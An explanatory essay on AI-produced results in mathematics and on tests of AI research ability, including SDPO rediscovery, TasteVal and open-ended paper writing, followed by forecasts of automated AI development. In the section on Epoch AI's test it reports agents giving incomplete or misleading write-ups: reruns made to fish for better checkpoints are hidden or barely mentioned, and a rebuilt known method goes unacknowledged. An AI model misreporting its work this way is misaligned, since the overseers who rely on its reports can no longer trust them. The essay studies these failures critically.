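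Claude's algorithm starts from a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. The method splits a large calculation into a tree of smaller ones, and the new algorithm skips the branches that lead only to unwanted entries. Because wanted entries share many branches, the algorithm can take fewer steps than the whole table has entries. The tables have to be huge, though. With 16 products, the simplest version of the proof needs at least 16¹⁸ customers, or about 5 × 10²¹.

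Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. The identity that worked came from a 1981 paper by Arnold Schönhage and was already part of Coppersmith's method. Earlier researchers had also done much of the remaining work by showing that a fast algorithm for the table problem would give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. They took this as evidence that the table problem was hard, but once Claude had a fast algorithm for it, their result implied that the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were false.

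This discovery was much closer to existing work than the grids from number theory were. Experts had the parts and roughly the right strategy, but no one had used the identity this way in the 45 years since it was published.

### Long walks on polyhedra

A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and one can walk along its edges between any two corners in at most three steps. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough on a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions, as they are on the cube (6 − 3 = 3). Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only about 5% more steps than n − d. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows much longer walks, up to some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d³.

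The question matters for the simplex method, which finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints by moving from corner to corner of a polyhedron. If even the shortest path can be extremely long, no rule for choosing the next corner can guarantee a quick answer.

OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes posing it in 2010 for Polymath3, an open collaboration that tried to prove or disprove it. In July 2026, Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, were still studying a version restricted to a special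 kind of path.

So we can't explain people's failure here by saying they neglected the right answer, though that partly explains their failure on the unit distance problem. People also couldn't have found the counterexample by testing shapes on a computer, because the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to Huiberts, who asked an AI model. The result is stronger than the problem required, because the walks remain too long even if each step can cross a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge.

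### A new code for unique games

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a kind of colouring puzzle. Each rule links two objects, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a solver can easily find it by colouring one object, following the rules from there, and trying another starting colour if the rules conflict.

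According to the conjecture, the puzzle becomes very hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. More precisely, given enough colours, it would be NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody can yet solve quickly. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard.

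OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz had always believed the conjecture, but many colleagues had not.

Proofs in this area usually encode each colour as a long string of symbols, so that checking a few symbols at random will expose an inconsistent colouring. The standard "long code" lists the answers to every yes-or-no question about the colour. With three colours there are 2³ = 8 such questions, so the string for red has eight answers. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI had used "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than the long code or the known "short code". Moshkovitz still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist.

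Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that an AI can invent a mathematical object, but people had also made real progress on the problem. Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had helped to show that the puzzle is hard when the best colouring obeys about half the rules, and Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) then discussed whether researchers were "halfway there".

Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a related conjecture about 4-to-1 games. They too had constructed a new code, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Their result implies that even if three colours are enough to colour a graph, finding a valid colouring with any larger fixed number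 of colours is NP-hard. OpenAI's results were stronger, but the human team had finished its main argument months earlier, without the AI's code.

### Whether people were about to solve them

Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how close people were to a solution. If a problem has gone unsolved for N years, the rule gives it a 1/(N + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. That is 1.2% for the unit distance conjecture after 80 years and 3.8% for Unique Games after 24. The figure for Unique Games is probably too low, given what Minzer's team had achieved.

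It is hard to believe that people were about to obtain most of the 372 major results that Aaronson counts in OpenAI's release of 6 October alone. Looking only at a few famous successes would be misleading, because if people had a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 well-known open problems this year, they would solve about ten, and those ten might look like surprising breakthroughs. Many researchers had been closing in on one of the 372 results, which concerns the limits of simple quantum circuits. Another result, on whether a suitable source of information lets a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently, was the opposite of what most experts expected.

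An expected answer can still require an original argument. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes an AI proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The proof rules out a type of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted, so someone who followed the field's prevailing view would have guessed the right answer. But nobody had proved the conjecture, and an attempt that Aaronson discussed on his blog in 2019 turned out to be wrong. A rediscovery test that compares only the conclusions of two abstracts would score the guess nearly as high as the proof.

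Another possible explanation is patience. In his contribution to the commentary by Alon and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls first thinking that OpenAI's model had proved the unit distance conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because one could imagine a computer finding a counterexample after many attempts, without deep insight.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints can be written in k bits, the expert could instead try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits would take about 1,000 attempts and 30 bits about a billion, so this is practical only when the hints are short. The hint "look for a counterexample" can be worth more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof. To an expert who thinks there is only a 5% chance that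 the conjecture is false, it is worth log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits.

Gowers guesses that an expert would need a fairly short list of hints to find the unit distance solution. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would take a much longer list, because it used several surprising ideas. In May, Gowers expected AI solutions that are harder to explain away to follow soon. The new code for unique games looks like such a solution, although nobody has measured how many hints an expert would have needed to find it.

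Even a long search requires some way to choose where to look, and in several of these cases the models looked where experts had not. The claim that models can only extend a field's trends is therefore false, at least in mathematics. Trend-following could still explain most rediscoveries of findings from ordinary papers, where the next step is much easier to guess.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

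People posed all four problems, which was a large part of the work. By the time the AI systems started, people had defined what would count as a solution, explained why it mattered and proved many partial results. For 3SUM and APSP, they had also identified a simpler problem whose solution would settle both.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) argues that AI contributions to mathematics have so far pursued fixed objectives within a fairly fixed set of concepts. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which definitions to write down. Gangloff thinks models don't yet explore like this, and cites Zahavy's argument that they can't leap to new premises.

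The Unique Games Conjecture shows the difference between posing a question and answering one. Khot stated the conjecture in 2002 without proving it, which gave other researchers a question to work on for 24 years and a way to connect many separate problems. An AI would achieve something comparable if it stated a conjecture that people then found worth years of effort. None of the four results is evidence for or against that ability, because each addressed an existing question.

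The distinction between solving problems and choosing them isn't completely sharp, because solving a hard problem involves choosing smaller questions. While working on the unit distance problem, OpenAI's model chose what to study next when it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look".

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a case in particle physics in which an AI came closer to choosing its own question. Physicists wanted to calculate the amplitudes for certain collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Amplitudes are numbers that determine the probability of different outcomes. Many had assumed that these amplitudes were zero in the simplest approximation. The physicists identified a special case in which they are not zero and calculated them by hand for small numbers of gluons.

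The expressions quickly became extremely long. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The AI therefore came up with the statement to prove, although people had chosen the subject and the special case. The physicists have since used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

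There is also evidence that people adopt methods introduced by AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams turned Claude's algorithm into a method for answering one query at a time, and used it to speed up many more problems. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month. It is too early to know whether the new code for unique games will become a standard tool, because people need time to understand it. The algorithm and the code are new concepts in a modest sense, but the AI systems introduced them to reach goals that people had set.

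Models may be able to learn part of the skill of choosing which results matter. Gangloff looked at Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and tried to predict which theorems its contributors had listed as main results. A simple formula used features such as the length of a theorem's statement and how many areas of mathematics its proof drew on. It ranked a main result above another theorem from the same area 78% of the time, about as well as a language model that had seen the proof. But people had already chosen to state all these theorems, and the formula reflects what mathematicians value now. Khosrowi warned that forecasts of what a research community is likely to select don't necessarily identify what deserves its attention.

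### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics suits AI partly because results are easy to check, as Gradient Flow's *An AI Math Breakthrough and the New Division of Labor* points out when comparing it with business uses. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts and corrected 14 others the next day, after a sign error came to light. Finding a comparable mistake in biology could take years. The Imperial College group spent several years on the experiments that confirmed how cf-PICIs spread.

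The ability to connect distant fields should carry over to experimental sciences. A system that finds a use for number theory in geometry might also find that a method from materials science could help a biologist. Theoretical physics falls between mathematics and experimental science. The physicists could check the gluon formula against known equations, but testing whether a theory describes the real world still requires measurements.

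Persistence helps much less in experimental research than in mathematics, because failed experiments are expensive. Suppose each idea has a 0.2% chance of working. A system that tries 1,000 proofs has an 86% chance of at least one success, and a computer can check them all. Testing 1,000 ideas with experiments that cost $50,000 each would cost $50 million. A laboratory that could afford only ten experiments would have a 2% chance of success. To reach 86%, it would need ideas that each had an 18% chance of working, about 90 times as high.

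## How models do at unseen methods and experiment choice in AI research

Most experiments in AI research are training runs on computers, so an AI agent can carry them out itself. This lets testers check whether a model's idea works, rather than whether it resembles a later paper. The research skills being tested would also let AI speed up its own development.

### Scoring the gain instead of the resemblance

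*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a rediscovery test, built by the research group Epoch AI, that scores ideas by their results. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new method for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The target was SDPO, which human researchers introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen that paper.

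When a model learns to program by ordinary reinforcement learning, it writes a program and receives a single number, such as 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. The number doesn't show which part was wrong, but the computer often returns an error message that does. SDPO shows the model this message and recalculates the probability the model gives each word of its attempt. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the message. If the model gave a wrong variable name a probability of 0.6 before reading the message and 0.1 after, training lowers the 0.6 towards 0.1 and mostly leaves the correct parts of the program alone.

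Each agent got 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

share of gain = (agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

If the existing method scored 40 and SDPO scored 50 (invented numbers), an agent whose method scored 41.5 would get 15%. An agent whose method also scored 50 would get 100%, even if it worked on a completely different principle. That method would be a miss on a test of resemblance, like the one by Ajith and colleagues. An agent that described SDPO perfectly but couldn't get it to work would get a hit on the resemblance test but 0% on this measure.

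Models often propose something other than what researchers did. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026 and found that models matched the broad directions of research but did far worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measured resemblance, so it can't show whether the approaches that differed would have worked.

Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. A more generous count, which did not adjust for the slower training that Sol's method caused, gave 35%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to, which a model that only follows the field could also have done. A weakness of scoring the gain is that a well-tuned old method earns as much credit as a new one.

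Random variation can also look like progress. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will average about 1.2 points above a typical run. On the invented scale above, that would look like 12% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye excluded such improvements. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

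It is hard to know how bad these results are, because no human team attempted the same task. SDPO is a published success, and other teams may have used as much compute on ideas that failed. If a good team had a 5% chance of finding something comparable per attempt, two equally good agents would both fail about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The misleading write-ups are a clearer failure, since a person would have to check everything such an agent reported.

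### Knowing the method without matching it

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Their training text probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering its details. For these models, the test couldn't show whether they would have invented the method, but it could still show whether they could use it.

Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the paper's result. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't acknowledge this, although it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several disappointing results and gave up. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it still didn't match the result.

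So we can't judge how good the first two models' ideas were from their low scores. An agent that had thought of SDPO by itself might have abandoned it after a few bad runs, as Fable 5.1 did. To judge the ideas separately from their implementation, we would need the same competent engineer to implement all of them.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates designing experiments from implementing them. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn call the skill they measure experimental research taste. It covers designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, but not choosing the problem.

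The eight tasks are secret, but one unused task has been published. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether that helps, and which pages are spam.

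Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same limits, and only the best human attempt on each task counted. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

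Both times are how long it took to reach the same score, which is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on seven of the eight tasks because it refused the other one. The multiplier is a geometric mean, so 8 on one task and 0.5 on another would average 2. Multipliers for different tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more, so Opus 5.5 can't be expected to be about twice as efficient on any particular task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

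A model can match an expert's score with much less computing time and still finish only slightly ahead. Progress on these tasks usually slows down, so an expert might need the last 20 of 40 hours to raise a score from 95 to 100. A model that reached 100 after 20 hours would have a compute multiplier of 2, even if it finished on only 103. This may explain why the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

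Opus 5.5 beat the experts without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the models' solutions by novelty, and none contained a part that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, of which 72% combined published parts in a new way, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a published part. Inventing a method may be a poor use of time when the goal is to raise a score in 40 hours on one chip. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents do research without internet access, it also found large differences in how well models chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no fundamentally new method.

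Trend-following would help in this test, because popular recipes are a good starting point. But a recipe's popularity doesn't show whether it suits 12 million tokens of Zulu, and the final score comes from hidden test data. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gives a rough idea of how well a model can do with recipes alone. Older models like it typically found one working solution and then only adjusted its settings, and o1's multiplier was 0.07. A better baseline would be a Researcher that always asked for the most popular published method. Nobody has measured that baseline's multiplier, but it would have to be far higher than o1's to explain the result for Opus 5.5.

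### Judging which idea will work

A good researcher needs some sense of how an experiment will turn out before running it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested language models on this using pairs of ideas from conference papers. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asks which one did better on more of the benchmarks in a paper that compared them. Researchers had already tried both methods, so predicting what they would try does not help a model answer.

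Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea from after June 2024, when the model's original training text ended. It chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without the training on pairs.

The 52% may reflect some knowledge, even though it is close to chance. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked the answer wrong if the model chose a different idea the second time. Suppose a model switched ideas on 30% of the questions and got 52% right overall. It would have been right on 74% of the questions it answered consistently (52/70).

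Human experts also judged 45 pairs about language processing, with five experts on each topic. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained model was right on 29. The best experts on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, were right on 27. With so few questions, the model's true accuracy on pairs like these could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair, so their results are weak evidence about the judgement of someone who has worked on a question for months.

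Wen and colleagues tested whether the model was simply picking the newer idea, which would often work because researchers mostly publish methods that beat older ones. The model did about as well when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference, although the model slightly favoured longer descriptions. It may have learned that certain families of methods tend to win, but if that pattern holds for new ideas, the model has learned something about what works and not just what is fashionable.

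Both ideas in each pair had been published, so the test contains few complete failures. Wen and colleagues therefore tried 35 unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI, which researchers had implemented for another study. Accuracy fell to 63.6%. This set tests judgement better, but it is very small. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that other models trained to compare ideas could also transfer the skill to Wen and colleagues' private test set.

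Jaffe and Sherburn set a harder version, in which models had to predict an experiment's actual score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. Predicting that each score will equal the last one, which is about the simplest form of trend-following, gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Random variation between training runs makes an error below 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, so they can predict something that the latest result alone doesn't show.

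Models look worse when the right answer is an expert's preference. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Fable 5 may have worse judgement, but disagreeing with experts isn't necessarily a mistake, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting real results.

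### Two questions from unpublished papers

In the hardest of these tests, a model had to turn a research question into a finished paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments.

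The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

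Both authors said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. A rediscovery test that compared only those hypotheses would have given the agents a high score. But the agents could have matched the authors by following the field, because the approaches that occur first to an expert are often the ones the literature makes obvious.

When the first experiments went badly, the agents quickly dropped their ideas after testing them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables gave up six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "a huge leap".

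An agent that relies on quick tests can easily discard good ideas. Suppose three of the six approaches were sound and each quick test had a 30% chance of detecting a sound approach. The agent would reject all three 34% of the time (0.7³). If larger experiments raised the chance of detection to 80%, the agent would reject all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³).

AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

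Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. No human newcomer tried to answer the same questions in six days, so we don't know how often a good researcher would have failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But some faults were objective. Both papers, for example, exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables.

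The study couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. These limits may also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

### Leading in one skill and failing in another

Some of the contrast between these results comes from testing different models. But Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to the level of the best experts. Fable 5.1, which gave up on SDPO, had a multiplier of about 1.7. The same model can therefore choose experiments about as well as an expert in one setting and do poor research in another. The tests differ in how much they leave to the model:

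| Test | What the model had to do | Feedback during the work | What testers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Judge which of two ideas works better | None | Published results and expert votes |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose and interpret experiments | A score after each experiment | The best expert attempt on each task |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a method and make it work | Scores from training runs | One successful human method |
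| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question in a paper | Written reviews by AI | The standard of a leading conference |

A clear score makes research much easier because it shows at once whether an experiment helped, so the Researcher can make progress through many small improvements. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. But the drop is consistent with what happened to Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had to decide for themselves what a convincing result would look like.

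Efficient experiments also can't make up for a missing idea. Suppose tuning known methods could never achieve more than 35% of SDPO's gain. An agent with a compute multiplier of 2.3 would get as much from 3,000 hours of computing as an expert would from 6,900. It would reach the 35% limit sooner, but it couldn't pass it without a new idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This weak statistical judgement wastes some runs when experiments are short and their scores have little noise, as in TasteVal. In a longer project, a model that misreads one early result may abandon the right idea and spend days on a worse one.

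People chose the problem in all four tests. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that people mostly still do so inside AI companies, where AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

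## What the scores imply for forecasts of automated research

A forecast of how much AI will speed up its own development depends on how well models do each part of the research, how much time each part takes, how far a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, and how quickly improvements get harder to find. A rediscovery score covers only a small part of this, the ability to come up with ideas.

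That piece could still matter a great deal if a shortage of good ideas is what slows everything else. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop. People also disagree about what kind of ideas AI progress depends on.

### If obvious steps are enough

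If most AI progress comes from steps that existing work already puts within reach, a system that only follows the field could still speed up that progress a lot. Khosrowi's point that hits can support only claims about acceleration would then matter little to a forecaster who is asking about acceleration.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for something close to this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Mathematicians care more about new concepts than about long lists of settled conjectures, so a system that can only solve well-defined problems gives them less than they want. AI companies, by contrast, want changes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and will use them even if nobody knows why they work. Patel thinks a very persistent system that can connect ideas from neighbouring areas could still find many easy gains in AI research.

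Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, which passes information between distant parts of a text. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that promptly took obvious steps would have produced the design behind most of today's language models two years sooner. But Douglas hasn't finished the blog post that makes this argument, and the ideas worth combining are easier to identify now than they were in 2015.

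*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) provides better evidence, from a study by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. The published example task from TasteVal also involves filtering web pages, and in that test the best model beat the experts without inventing anything. Companies' private datasets may have improved for other reasons, though.

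Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize, without that ability. Someone had to pose that problem first, but in AI research, researchers already know some of the important questions, such as how to train an equally good model with half the compute.

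### If the obvious steps run out

The transformer also gave researchers a huge number of new things to try. A system that had spent the same years improving older networks might have produced steady small gains without reaching the design that made the larger ones possible. If such ideas are rare and AI doesn't come up with them, faster work will use up the obvious steps, and researchers will then have to wait for the next such idea. Patel's example therefore supports the other side equally well, unless the transformer was an obvious step in 2015.

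Many similar systems may also take the same research steps. If 100 researchers each have an independent 2% chance of thinking of an idea, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If 100 copies of a model all produce similar ideas, the chance could stay close to 2%. Using different models may not help much, since Bisht and colleagues got only 3.6 effectively distinct hypotheses from ten models.

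A company can reduce crowding among its own agents by letting each one see what the others are trying. In the experiment by Artiles and colleagues, this made Claude's ideas far more varied. Rival companies keep their research secret, so their systems could run the same experiments without anyone noticing. If a company published a forecast of promising directions, researchers might treat it as a plan and crowd into those directions too.

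### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project would take people 100 days. Of these, 20 depend on ideas that AI doesn't speed up, and AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days, so the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is 100/28, or about 3.6. If s is the share of research time that depends on ideas AI does not speed up, and k is the speed-up of the rest, then

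speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share that AI doesn't speed up (s) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/s, because the slow part still takes its full time even if everything else is instant. With s at 0.2, making the rest of the work 100 times faster instead of ten times raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Cutting s to 0.05 while k stays at 10 raises it from 3.6 to 6.9. So once AI is fast at ordinary work, the forecast depends mostly on s.

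Crowding lowers k, the speed-up of the automated part of research. If ten systems did only as much useful work as 3.6 independent ones, k would be 3.6 instead of 10. With s, the share of research that isn't automated, at 0.2, the overall speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.4.

### How the slow share can change

The share s is unlikely to stay fixed. In the urn model, every new colour brings further new colours, and research findings similarly make further steps possible. The more steps they make possible, the longer AI can continue before the field needs another rare idea.

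In a simple model, a rare idea takes people two months and opens one ordinary step. Each ordinary step takes them one month and opens m further ordinary steps on average. If m is below 1, the chain ends after an average of 1/(1 − m) ordinary steps. With m at 0.875, that is 8 steps, so people working alone would spend 2 months out of every 10 on the rare idea, which makes s 0.2.

| Further steps opened by each step (m) | Ordinary steps per rare idea | s | Speed-up with k = 10 |
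|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 0.05 | 7.0 |

A fairly small change in m makes a large difference. If m reaches 1 or more, a chain can go on indefinitely, and s shrinks towards zero. The urn always meets this condition, because each new colour adds at least one other, but research may not. Many findings lead to no others, and m could fall as a field works through the consequences of its last big idea.

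A field may also start with a backlog of obvious steps that nobody has had time to take. While AI works through the backlog, no step has to wait for a rare idea, so research speeds up by the full factor of k. A forecast that extrapolated a tenfold speed-up from that period would be far too high if the speed-up later fell to 3.6.

AI could also lower s by getting better at coming up with the rare ideas. Hits on surprising targets give some evidence about this. Hits on obvious targets give less, because they mostly concern work already in the faster part of the formula.

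### What Anthropic's figures show

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation holds only if the remaining 74% of the work is no harder to hand over than the first 26%. Companies probably hand over the easiest work first, in which case the last part will take longer than the trend suggests. Claude could also lead a piece of work without having come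 up with the idea for it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the speed-up more directly by spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

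The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had most of the best evidence removed, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

If the speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If Claude had helped only with the 26% of the work that it led, the speed-up would have been at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if that work had taken no time. So Claude probably also speeds up the work that people lead, though either estimate could be off.

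A speed-up of 1.8 is consistent with very different values of s, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up. AI could be doubling the speed of nearly everything (k = 2, s = 0.11), and then the eventual limit is about 9. Or it could be doing half of the work ten times faster and not helping with the other half (k = 10, s = 0.51), and then the limit is about 2 and Anthropic has almost reached it. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against the lower limit, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

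### Research taste in forecasting models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats research taste as a separate skill in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, its research taste matches the best human researcher's, and AI research no longer requires people. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or a lack of compute slows progress.

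Taste matters so much in this model because compute limits the number of experiments. A company might have enough chips for 100 experiments a week and enough engineers to program them. If AI made the programming ten times faster, the company could still run only 100. But if AI chose the experiments better, so that ten of them led to an improvement instead of five, progress would double on the same chips.

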